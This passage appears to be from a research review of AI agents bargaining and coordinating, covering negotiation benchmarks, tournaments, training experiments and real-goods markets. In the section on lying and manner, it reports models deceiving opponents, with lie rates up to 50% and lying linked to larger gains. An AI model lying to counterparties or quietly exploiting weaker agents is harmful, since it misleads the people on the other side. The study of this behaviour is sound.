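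This supports the optimists, since it suggests that models stop needing special help as they become more capable. The scaffold gave the models no new information about the job or the other side. It made them take steps they could already take, and GPT-5 did about as well without it. But Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's strongest model when it came out, gained as much from the scaffold as Gemini-2.5-Flash did. A model can be very capable in general and still not use that capability in a negotiation unless prompted.

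Some of the gains are also less impressive than they look, because the averages cover only the runs that ended in a verified agreement. Gemini-2.5-Flash reached one in 12 of 20 runs with the scaffold, compared with all 20 without it, and Grok-3 in 15 instead of 19. If the other runs counted as zero, both models would have done worse with the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4.5 would still have gained. Cosentino and colleagues also found in their car sales that prompts of this kind don't always help.

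Zhu and colleagues also held a tournament in which different models negotiated over a job offer, a patent licence and the price of a building job. Without scaffolds, GPT-5 came first. Gemini-2.5-Flash came fourth, ahead of Gemini-3-Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, though the gaps among those three are within the margin of error. Leaving aside the effects of role and who speaks first, the ratings imply that GPT-5 would take about 55% of the surplus from Gemini-2.5-Flash and 64% from ERNIE-4.5, which came last.

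The models' ranking changed with the task. Claude Opus 4.5 came first in the two negotiations with several terms, although it had created little joint value when negotiating with a copy of itself. Gemini-2.5-Flash created the least joint value but was still competitive when claiming a share. Finding joint gains and claiming them seem to be largely separate abilities in these models. Poor arithmetic was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Grok-3 scored only 15% for accurate calculation and came fifth in the tournament, while GPT-5.2 scored 100% and came third.

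GPT-5 also negotiated with the students themselves, using the scaffold in every session. The students had just been coached in the kind of negotiation they faced. In 68 sessions over the price of a small property, GPT-5 took 60% of the surplus. In 40 sessions over a job offer with several terms, the students took 54%, too close to half to show that either side was better. A frontier model of 2025 therefore negotiated at least as well as people who had spent a semester learning to negotiate.

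### Lying and manner

More capable models were not consistently more honest. Zhu and colleagues had language models judge the transcripts without knowing which models had written them. The judges found lie rates of about 40% for Gemini-3-Pro, 34% for GPT-5.2 and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but only 16% for Grok-3 and 11% for Grok-4. These differences seem to depend mostly on which company made the model.

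Models often lied more when price was the only issue. The lying rate for o4-mini rose from 6% in negotiations over several terms to 47% in negotiations over price alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 23% to 50%. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents negotiating only over price have little to argue with except claims that nobody can check, such as a rival quote or an urgent deadline. If so, simple forms of proof might reduce lying more than better models would.

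Models that lied more than their opponents won about two percentage points more of the surplus for a typical difference in lie rates. This is a correlation, so the lies may not have caused the gain. The tests also included no later dealings in which a lie could hurt the models. Even if they had, lying might not have damaged the models' reputations, because GPT-5.2, one of the more frequent liars, received one of the two highest scores for reputation.

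The way agents speak can also affect the agreements they reach. In an international competition led by researchers at MIT, 286 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, which then held 182,812 negotiations. Agents that came across as warm reached agreement more often, and they created more value when there were joint gains to find. Dominant agents were especially good at claiming value. An owner can therefore change an agent's results through instructions alone.

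Liang and Xu repeated their main experiment with agents that could exchange only numbers. The rate of agreement fell from 98.9% to 96.4%, and the surplus realised from 95.4% to 92.8%. The differences between models from different makers largely remained, which suggests that much of a model's bargaining style must lie in the offers it makes and accepts rather than in its wording.

### Thinking longer

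Developers can also improve a model's performance by letting it reason longer before it answers. When Liang and Xu did this with GPT-5.2, it reached agreement faster, but the deals were no better and the division didn't change.

Longer reasoning may help least when the agents can't talk. In *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) used a game in which two players see disks of different values on a board and privately assign each disk to one of the two players. If they agree on a disk, the chosen player gets its value. If they disagree, both lose a fifth of its value. The players need a rule that both will think of, such as giving each disk to the closer player, but each would prefer a rule that favours itself.

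Aharon and colleagues paired two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-oss model with choices that students had made in an earlier study. These are the average payoffs with the basic prompt:

| | Model's payoff | Student's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-20B | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Low reasoning effort | 28.2 | 24.9 |
| Medium reasoning effort | 28.3 | 26.8 |
| High reasoning effort | 29.0 | 24.6 |

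The larger model did no better for itself than the smaller one, but it avoided many pointless disputes, and the students' payoff rose by 70%. More reasoning effort had no consistent effect on either side.

Aharon and colleagues saw the same thing in simpler games, where players try to pick the same item from a list. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long justification and then fell back on an arbitrary rule, such as taking the first option. Such a rule doesn't help if the other player sees the list in a different order. This fits Schelling's view that an agent can't work out shared clues from the payoffs, however long it thinks.

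The optimists hope that similar training will lead agents to the same clues. This was most true within a family of models, whose members matched each other more often than models from different families did. Across families, the best remedy was a prompt asking for the option most culturally relevant to people. With it, a mixed group of models matched at least as often as people did on both sets of questions. Agents from different developers may therefore be able to coordinate well if they are told what kind of option to choose.

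### What training adds

Training might produce a good bargainer even if capability alone doesn't. In *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) first identified what good bargaining looks like. Five models haggled over 600 second-hand and retail goods, in every pairing and both roles, in 15,000 negotiations. In a third of the cases, the lowest price the seller would accept was above the highest the buyer would pay, so no deal could benefit both.

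OpenAI's o3 took the largest share of the surplus in both roles, 47% as a buyer and 77% as a seller. It also closed the most deals, 98% of those worth making as a buyer and 96% as a seller. As a seller, it opened at about three times its lowest acceptable price, while the others opened at about twice theirs, and then lowered its price faster than any of them. Gemini-2.5-Flash conceded fastest as a buyer, yet it closed the fewest deals, 86%, and took only 24% of the surplus. These high closing rates don't contradict Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit, which applies to agents that hold out whenever doing so benefits them.

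Some models' weaknesses were clearer against a strong opponent. When no good deal existed, GPT-4.1 sold at a loss in 11.5% of cases with o3 as the buyer, compared with 2.3% across all its opponents. Testing an agent against easy opponents could therefore make it look safer than it is.

Bergemann and colleagues then trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B, in two stages. In the first, the models learned to imitate negotiations between copies of DeepSeek-R1. In the second, they negotiated with GPT-4.1 and learned by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. Here is how Qwen3-8B did as a buyer against GPT-4.1:

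| | Before training | After imitation | After reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of surplus in completed deals | 22% | 41% | 20% |
| Worthwhile deals closed | 54% | 70% | 70% |
| Share × deals closed | 12% | 29% | 14% |

Imitation more than doubled what the model earned, and reinforcement then undid most of the gain. In most other cases, imitation raised the model's share but made it close fewer deals. As a seller, Qwen3-14B went from closing 97% of worthwhile deals to 49%. Its share can't have risen enough to make up for this, so it earned less overall until reinforcement raised its closing rate to 99% and returned its share to about where it had started.

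The reward caused this, because part of it was the model's share of the surplus, which counted as zero both when the model sensibly walked away and when it accepted a losing deal. Walking away earned nothing extra, so the models learned to make deals. When no good deal existed, Qwen3-8B, selling to GPT-4.1, still made a deal in 4% of cases before training, 0.5% after imitation learning and 4% after reinforcement learning. That last rate rose to 6.5% against o3-mini, which it had not met in training. A penalty for losing money might well fix this fault, but the result is still a warning against expecting skill to appear by itself in agents trained on rewards, because they will learn whatever the reward favours.

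What the models learned by imitation carried over to new opponents. On the cheapest goods, where there was least room for a deal, Qwen3-8B's share as a buyer against o3-mini rose from 2% to 32%. It had apparently learned to scale its offers to the value of the goods rather than just memorising prices.

Better feedback can help without any training. Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, asked 180 people which of two negotiations a buyer had handled better, and built a score out of 3 from their answers. The score combines the buyer's share of the surplus, how far the buyer moved the price from the seller's opening offer towards the seller's cost, and how closely the goods matched what the buyer wanted. Suppose a seller with costs of $400 asks for $550, and a buyer with a limit of $500 pays $450 for exactly what it wanted. The buyer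 gets half of the surplus and moves the price two-thirds of the way to cost, so it scores about 2.2.

Oh and colleagues then prompted models to estimate the seller's cost and use these measures to plan their offers. The average score rose from 1.26 to 1.58 for an older group of models, including GPT-4o and Gemini-1.5-Pro, and from 1.56 to 1.77 for a newer group, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The newer models started higher and gained less, as with the PieArena scaffold, though the two groups faced different sellers. Even GPT-5.1 in its reasoning mode improved a little. Some improvement was to be expected because the prompts described what the score measures, but deal rates and prices followed much the same pattern.

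Oh and colleagues also tried an older method that fixes the buyer's offers in advance, raising them steadily from half its budget to all of it. The newer models closed only 36% of single-product deals this way, compared with 96% when they chose their own offers. Fixing the offers can therefore worsen the results of a model that can already adapt.

### From tests to far more capable agents

The strongest models in these comparisons came out in late 2025, and developers have released stronger ones since. The errors that fell most sharply with capability, such as accepting a contract that loses money, will probably become rarer still. Whether bargaining styles will converge is harder to predict. They differed between models of about equal capability, which suggests they depend on how each company trains its models. A more capable model with the same training might pursue the same style more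 effectively.

High scores in these tests are little evidence that an agent would avoid the worst failures that bargaining theory predicts, such as a war over which standard of fairness to apply. The rules gave each agent its exact payoff for every outcome, and every agreement took effect automatically. No agent could attack another, rewrite its own goals or lock in a demand before the talks began. Liang and Xu also set both sides' outside options to zero, so neither could threaten to leave for something better.

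Small stakes may also have made the models easier to deal with. They were assistants playing a part, and losing a negotiation had no consequences for them. An agent with more at stake might hold out longer and lie more, or it might take more care to avoid a breakdown. The reinforcement experiment shows how quickly a new reward can change a model's behaviour, so we shouldn't assume that agents trained to win will be as accommodating as today's models.

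The tests also don't show whether the demands of negotiation can outgrow capability. The strongest models already realise 99% of the surplus in Liang and Xu's game, so it can't measure much further progress. Tournaments avoid this problem because the opponents improve too, but the average share stays at half however good everyone becomes. To test whether agents are keeping up, researchers would have to add issues, parties and hidden facts as the models improve, and measure how much joint value they lose. The scaffold experiment gives a small hint of what might happen. In negotiations with several terms, the extra tracking and planning reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's calculation accuracy from 80% to 57%, while GPT-5.2 stayed at 100%.

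When Liang and Xu matched the three makers' strongest models against each other, all 1,440 negotiations ended in a deal. Gemini-3-Pro's opening demands for more than 80% of the surplus never caused a breakdown, because neither side was bound to its first demand and both could still give way.

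## Whether stronger agents gain at the expense of weaker ones, and how groups fare

Those three models were about equally capable. In practice, people with the best agents will often bargain with people who have cheaper ones, and many agents may want the same resource at once. A stronger agent can leave both sides better off by finding better deals. But if it mainly wins a larger share for its own side, other agents will need more skill to keep what they have.

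### More to divide, divided less evenly

In *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues ran more than 5,000 games with over 30 language models to find out whether stronger agents gain at the expense of weaker ones. They used three types of game: dividing a set of items, bargaining over the terms of a treaty, and participatory budgeting, in which agents decide together which shared projects to pay for.

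The researchers varied the agents' capability, how much reasoning they could do before answering, the number of agents (up to ten) and how strongly their interests conflicted. They measured capability by a model's rating on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one.

A large share can be fair, so judging fairness requires a benchmark. The Princeton senior thesis *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* (2026), which covers the same kinds of game, uses Nash's solution for the first two. For budgeting, it uses *Lindahl* cost sharing, in which each party pays in proportion to how much it values the project. Suppose a project costs $60 and is worth $90 to Alice and $30 to Bob. Alice would pay $45 and Bob $15. If Alice persuades Bob to pay $25, the project still creates $60 of joint value, but Bob gains only $5 instead of $15.

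More capable agents raised the joint value and also took more from weaker ones. Results shifted from fair to exploitative within the range of the leading models. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help, which agrees with what Aharon and colleagues found in their game, in which the agents didn't talk.

The thesis found some of the strongest signs of exploitation in treaty bargaining, whereas Zhang, Chen and colleagues found that treaty bargaining was steadier than the other games when agents differed in capability. In budgeting, the thesis found that when money was short, the agents' main problem was failing to coordinate.

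A stronger agent can be good for the total and bad for its partner. Suppose two companies bargain through AI agents over a deal that could be worth up to $100, with these results:

| | First company | Second company | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both use basic agents | $40 | $40 | $80 |
| Only the first uses a better agent | $55 | $35 | $90 |
| Both use better agents | $49 | $49 | $98 |

The first company's better agent adds $10 of joint value but leaves the second company $5 worse off. Zhang, Chen and colleagues conclude that choosing a more capable agent does not guarantee a *Pareto improvement*, a change that makes someone better off and no one worse off.

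*Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* reports that when interests conflict strongly, a model's results no longer rise steadily with its capability, so a more capable model sometimes does worse than a less capable one.

### A market for used belongings

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested agents of unequal strength by having them trade real goods. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees for a few minutes each about what they wanted to sell and buy. Each employee had $100 to spend. For a week, Claude agents posted listings, haggled and closed deals on the company's messaging system without checking with anyone.

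Anthropic ran four versions of the market in parallel. In two, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. The deals were real in only one of the all-Opus markets, where agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 and the employees then met to exchange the goods.

For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was roughly an eighth of the average price of about $20. Some gaps were much larger. Opus sold a lab-grown ruby for $65, while Haiku sold it for $35. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku, when the average person took part in about five.

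The price estimates may be too high because Anthropic couldn't control which agents dealt with each other. If Opus was better at finding keen buyers, some of the extra money came from finding them rather than from haggling, although finding good deals is also part of bargaining skill.

By these estimates, the buyer's and seller's advantages almost cancel out, so the price would rise by only 23 cents if both sides of a sale switched from Haiku to Opus. Opus's price gains came at the expense of the person on the other side.

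The people on the losing side didn't notice. Participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale where 4 means fair to both parties. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one of the mixed markets and Haiku in the other. When they compared the results without knowing which model had produced them, 17 preferred Opus's and 11 preferred Haiku's, a split that could easily be due to chance. They may have cared more about which things they got than about a few dollars. But people who can't tell that an agent is losing them money have little reason to replace it.

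Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference to the price. Sellers who asked for aggressive tactics got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in their interviews. Once Anthropic allowed for this, the remaining difference was about $1 and could have been chance. Buyers who asked for aggressive tactics paid no less than others. The agents could follow instructions about style, though. When one employee asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, the agent haggled over a folding bicycle in character.

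This fits poorly with the MIT competition, where warm and dominant agents got different results. Competitors there wrote whole strategies for their agents, while most of the employees gave Claude only a few remarks in a short interview. Detailed instructions may therefore affect results even if brief ones don't.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Project Swap* reported a similar but more controlled test in which agents traded books for employees at six offices. The researchers reran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions, and again the model affected the negotiations more than the instructions did. However, the markets fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, which better negotiating can't make up for. After a five-minute chat, agents were right 61% of the time about which of two books their owner would prefer, compared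 with 50% for guessing.

### What a weaker agent loses

Project Deal compared only two models. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had nine models haggle over cars, electronics and houses. Both sides knew the retail price, but only the seller knew the wholesale cost, and the buyer had to stay within a budget.

The researchers also tested six sizes of one model, Qwen2.5, from half a billion to 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The larger versions generally got bigger discounts as buyers and gave smaller ones as sellers, both against each other and against DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators in the study. All six come from the same maker and generation, so this is fairly good evidence that size itself helps.

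To measure what a weak agent would lose, the researchers took 39 cases in which every pairing had reached a deal. These are the average discounts from the retail price when each model dealt with DeepSeek-R1:

| Model | Discount it got as buyer | Discount it gave as seller |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 3.0% | 17.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.1% | 13.1% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 5.1% | 11.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (a copy) | 6.1% | 6.1% |

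The weak buyers paid about 2% more than DeepSeek-R1 did, and the weak sellers took in 9.5% less. The weak buyers lost less partly because strong sellers conceded little to anyone. Even DeepSeek-R1 got only 6.1% off the retail price as a buyer, so a weak buyer had little to lose unless it paid more than retail. But GPT-3.5 lost half the discount that a strong buyer would have won.

The sellers' profits also fall by more than 9.5%, because that figure measures revenue. Suppose a seller pays $80 for goods with a retail price of $100. After a 6% discount, it makes a profit of $14. The three weak sellers gave discounts of about 14% on average, which would leave a profit of only $6.

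Some weak models lost money without much pressure from the other side. Qwen2.5-7B went over budget in 12% of cases as a buyer and sold below cost in 8% as a seller. Several buyers told the seller how much they could spend, and some then paid more than the retail price. Buyers with larger budgets also tended to haggle less, even though their instructions were to get the lowest price possible.

### Capability and the maker's style

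Liang and Xu found that a model's maker predicts how the surplus is divided better than the model's capability does. The choice of models may explain why this seems to conflict with the results above. Project Deal and the Qwen tests each compared models from one company, which are likely to differ less in style and more in capability, while Liang and Xu's matches between makers paired models of nearly equal capability.

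The study by Zhang, Chen and colleagues is harder to reconcile with theirs, since it covers more than 30 models and still finds that stronger agents take more. The most likely explanation is the range of ability among the models. If some are far behind others, a general trend can be clear even though style decides most contests between models of similar ability. The results in *The Automated but Risky Game* fit this explanation. GPT-3.5 was the weakest bargainer in both roles. Among the better models, o3 won the best prices, but GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-R1 made the largest total profits as sellers because they combined good prices with more sales.

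An owner therefore can't rely on a general ranking to choose between two leading models, but can expect a much older or smaller model to do worse. A direct test would pair weak and strong models from several makers in every combination and estimate both effects at once.

### What it takes to keep up

Stronger opponents give an owner a reason to get a stronger agent, but the resulting competition isn't necessarily wasteful. In the example of the two companies, each does better with a better agent whatever the other does. If both upgrade, each earns $49 instead of $40, so both would still come out ahead if the better agents cost $3 each.

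Now suppose the basic agents already realise $98 of joint value and split it evenly. If one company upgrades alone, it gets $58 and the other gets $40. If both upgrade, each gets $49 again but has paid $3 for the better agent, so both are worse off than if neither had upgraded. Still, neither can safely save the $3, because it would lose $9 if it were the only one with a basic agent.

Simple deals are closer to the second case. In Liang and Xu's game, even the weakest tier realised 91% of the possible surplus, so better agents could add little and would mostly compete over shares. Negotiations with many terms leave more joint value to find, so an upgrade on one side may recover its cost without hurting the other.

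A weaker agent can also protect itself with much less skill than it would need to win. In these markets, even a far stronger agent needed the other side's consent, whereas in a fight it might be able to take what it wanted. An agent that knows its limit and reliably refuses anything worse can't lose money on a deal, even if it gets little of the surplus. Older models such as GPT-3.5 couldn't do this consistently, but most newer ones can, as TERMS-Bench found in cases where no good deal was possible.

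Other remedies would reduce the gap between agents. The planning prompts that Zhu and colleagues tested in PieArena helped several weaker models much more than the strongest ones. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses proposals to give everyone access to a basic level of service, and to certify agents so that they deal only with others of similar ability. However, certification would leave agents with fewer trading partners, and strong agents would have a reason to avoid it or pretend to be weaker. Sellers could instead post fixed prices, which leave a strong buyer nothing to negotiate.

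The paper says that none of this is likely to be easy. It also points out that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that people's own agents could help reduce that power. A shopper with a mediocre agent might lose a little to a shop with a good one and still do better than with no agent at all.

### Groups that can't talk

All the agents in a group can lose even if none exploits another. Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, had seven agents repeatedly decide whether to use a shared resource with room for only some of them, such as a set of charging points. An agent scored a point if it used the resource when there was enough room or stayed away when there wasn't, and lost a point otherwise. The agents couldn't talk, make offers or make binding commitments, so they didn't negotiate.

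Each agent runs a very small, old language model such as GPT-2. The model is given the number of agents that tried to use the resource in recent rounds and predicts the next number. Separate code then converts this prediction into the probability that the agent tries to use the resource. Johnson made the system more sophisticated in stages by replacing identical models with different ones, adding a learning rule that adjusts how far each agent follows or opposes its model's prediction, and letting agents with similar habits form groups. The "intelligence" in the title refers to these changes, which did not make any agent better at reasoning.

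The simplest agents decide at random whether to use the resource, with a probability that matches its capacity. If there is room for two of the seven agents, each tries with probability 2/7, and together they overload the resource in about 32% of rounds. These random agents caused the fewest overloads when there was room for fewer than about half of the agents. With more room, the groups that combined different models with learning did better, and their overloads fell almost to zero.

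Johnson attributes the switch to the groups that the agents form. They often split into two opposed groups of three, with one agent left over. When one group tries and the other stays away, demand is three or four, which exceeds a capacity of two but not a capacity of four.

He also reports that some individual agents do very well while the system fails. When the resource had room for only one agent, the most successful kind of agent won 84% of rounds, although the resource was overloaded in 91.5% of them. An agent can win an overloaded round only by staying away, so most of these wins went to agents that did not use the resource and so were not taking it from the others.

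Johnson cites a test with much larger models as support. In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson (2026) put four agents in a similar game with room for two. A group of larger models, including GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds, compared with 53.8% for smaller models, including GPT-3.5. Four agents tossing fair coins would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

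This comparison is weak evidence that capability makes groups worse. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the two sets of runs may also have differed in the agents' personalities and in how randomly the agents chose. Personality had a large effect. When three large models shared a resource with room for one, cautious agents overloaded it in 25% of rounds and optimistic agents in 89%.

The coin toss is also a misleading standard. The agents were told to win as many rounds as possible, not to protect the resource. Under this scoring, if all four agents independently follow the same random strategy and none can gain by departing from it, each tries about 65% of the time and they overload the resource in about 57% of rounds. The smaller models were close to that figure. Much of the damage that Mori and Johnson measured would therefore occur even with ideal players, because the rules reward winning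 rounds rather than what the group needs.

Capable models don't always do worse in such games either. In *DPBench* (2026), five agents compete for resources and can *deadlock*, meaning that none of them can make progress. When the agents acted simultaneously without communicating, groups of GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of runs, compared with 55% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 90% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Agents choosing at random deadlocked in 13%, but there were too few runs to distinguish this from GPT-5.2's result. When the agents took turns, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash never deadlocked. Opus 4.5 still did in 60% of runs, because its agents kept waiting for each other.

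### Agents with the same idea

Much newer models still have trouble sharing a resource when they can't talk. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Nine agents each had one job left and one last chance to send it to a server. Server A could complete six jobs and server B two, so the group could finish at most eight.

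A had recently been down, and the official report still listed it as unavailable. But every agent saw a record of a job that had just succeeded there. With four of the five models, nearly every agent then chose A. Those groups finished six jobs and left B idle. Agents using the fifth model, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, tended to choose B and finished fewer than five jobs on average.

Whether A is a good choice depends on what the other agents choose. If eight agents choose A, a ninth would have a two-thirds chance of success there but would be certain to succeed at B. However, the agents had identical prompts and could not communicate, so they had no way to settle which of them should go to B. If they all chose independently with the same probability, their best strategy would be to pick A about 74% of the time, which would finish 7.4 jobs on average. Almost all the Sol and Opus agents chose A,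 even though they reasoned before answering. When the researchers told Claude Haiku 5.5 agents how many others remained, all of them still chose A.

Giving each of the nine agents a different number helped more, even though Ezaki and colleagues didn't say what the number was for. With different numbers, Sol's groups finished 7.25 jobs on average, and so did Gemini's. When all nine agents saw the same number, Sol's groups finished only 5.12, because whole groups sometimes shifted towards B together. Haiku ignored its number unless it also had a rule for using it.

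Optimists hope that similarly trained agents will coordinate easily because they will notice the same clues. This similarity helps when agents need to make the same choice, such as picking the same item from a list, but it hurts when they need to make different choices, as they often do when dividing something. If two agents both want the larger share, one has to give way, and they can't determine which one by reasoning identically from the same information.

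Real negotiators can talk, and a single message saying who would take B might have solved the problem. When the researchers gave Haiku and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna a second round in which to resubmit rejected jobs, the loss disappeared, although nearly all the agents still chose A first. The experiment therefore shows a failure that more capability hasn't removed, but it doesn't show that the task was too hard for the agents, who lacked a way to take different roles.

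### When groups grow

Communication also creates problems as groups grow. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative* (2026), agents were told to help each other and could do so without losing anything, but capability did not predict which of the eight models cooperated. When the researchers increased the number of agents from 10 to 20, most models completed more tasks in total but less efficiently. On one measure of efficiency, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 99.8% to 73.2% and o3-mini from 95.4% to 46.8%. The agents struggled to handle requests and submit finished work on time.

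Of all these experiments, this one comes closest to showing that the demands of negotiation can exceed capability in the absolute sense. Doubling the group more than quadruples the number of pairs, and the agents lost efficiency even though their interests didn't conflict. But the models stayed the same while the group grew, so the result shows only that larger groups are harder for a given model, not that groups will grow faster than models improve. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* did vary capability, and found that stronger agents created more joint value.

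There is better evidence that an agent must keep up with its rivals. The experiments show that a gap in capability costs the weaker side money, but they don't show that the gap becomes harder to close, or that two equally matched agents do worse as both improve.

Falling behind in capability might hurt an agent more in larger groups. The thesis version of *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions* includes preliminary games with more than two agents, in which capable agents kept their advantage and sometimes increased it, partly through coalitions. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol are dividing $100, and any two of them can agree on a split without the third. Alice can offer Bob $35 to join a deal that leaves Carol with nothing, and if Bob hesitates, she can make Carol the same offer. If only Alice and Carol were negotiating, Alice would need Carol's consent.

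Bob and Carol could do better by joining forces and taking $50 each, which would leave Alice with nothing, however capable it was. They would have to see this opportunity before Alice divided them, and each would have to trust the other to reject Alice's next offer.
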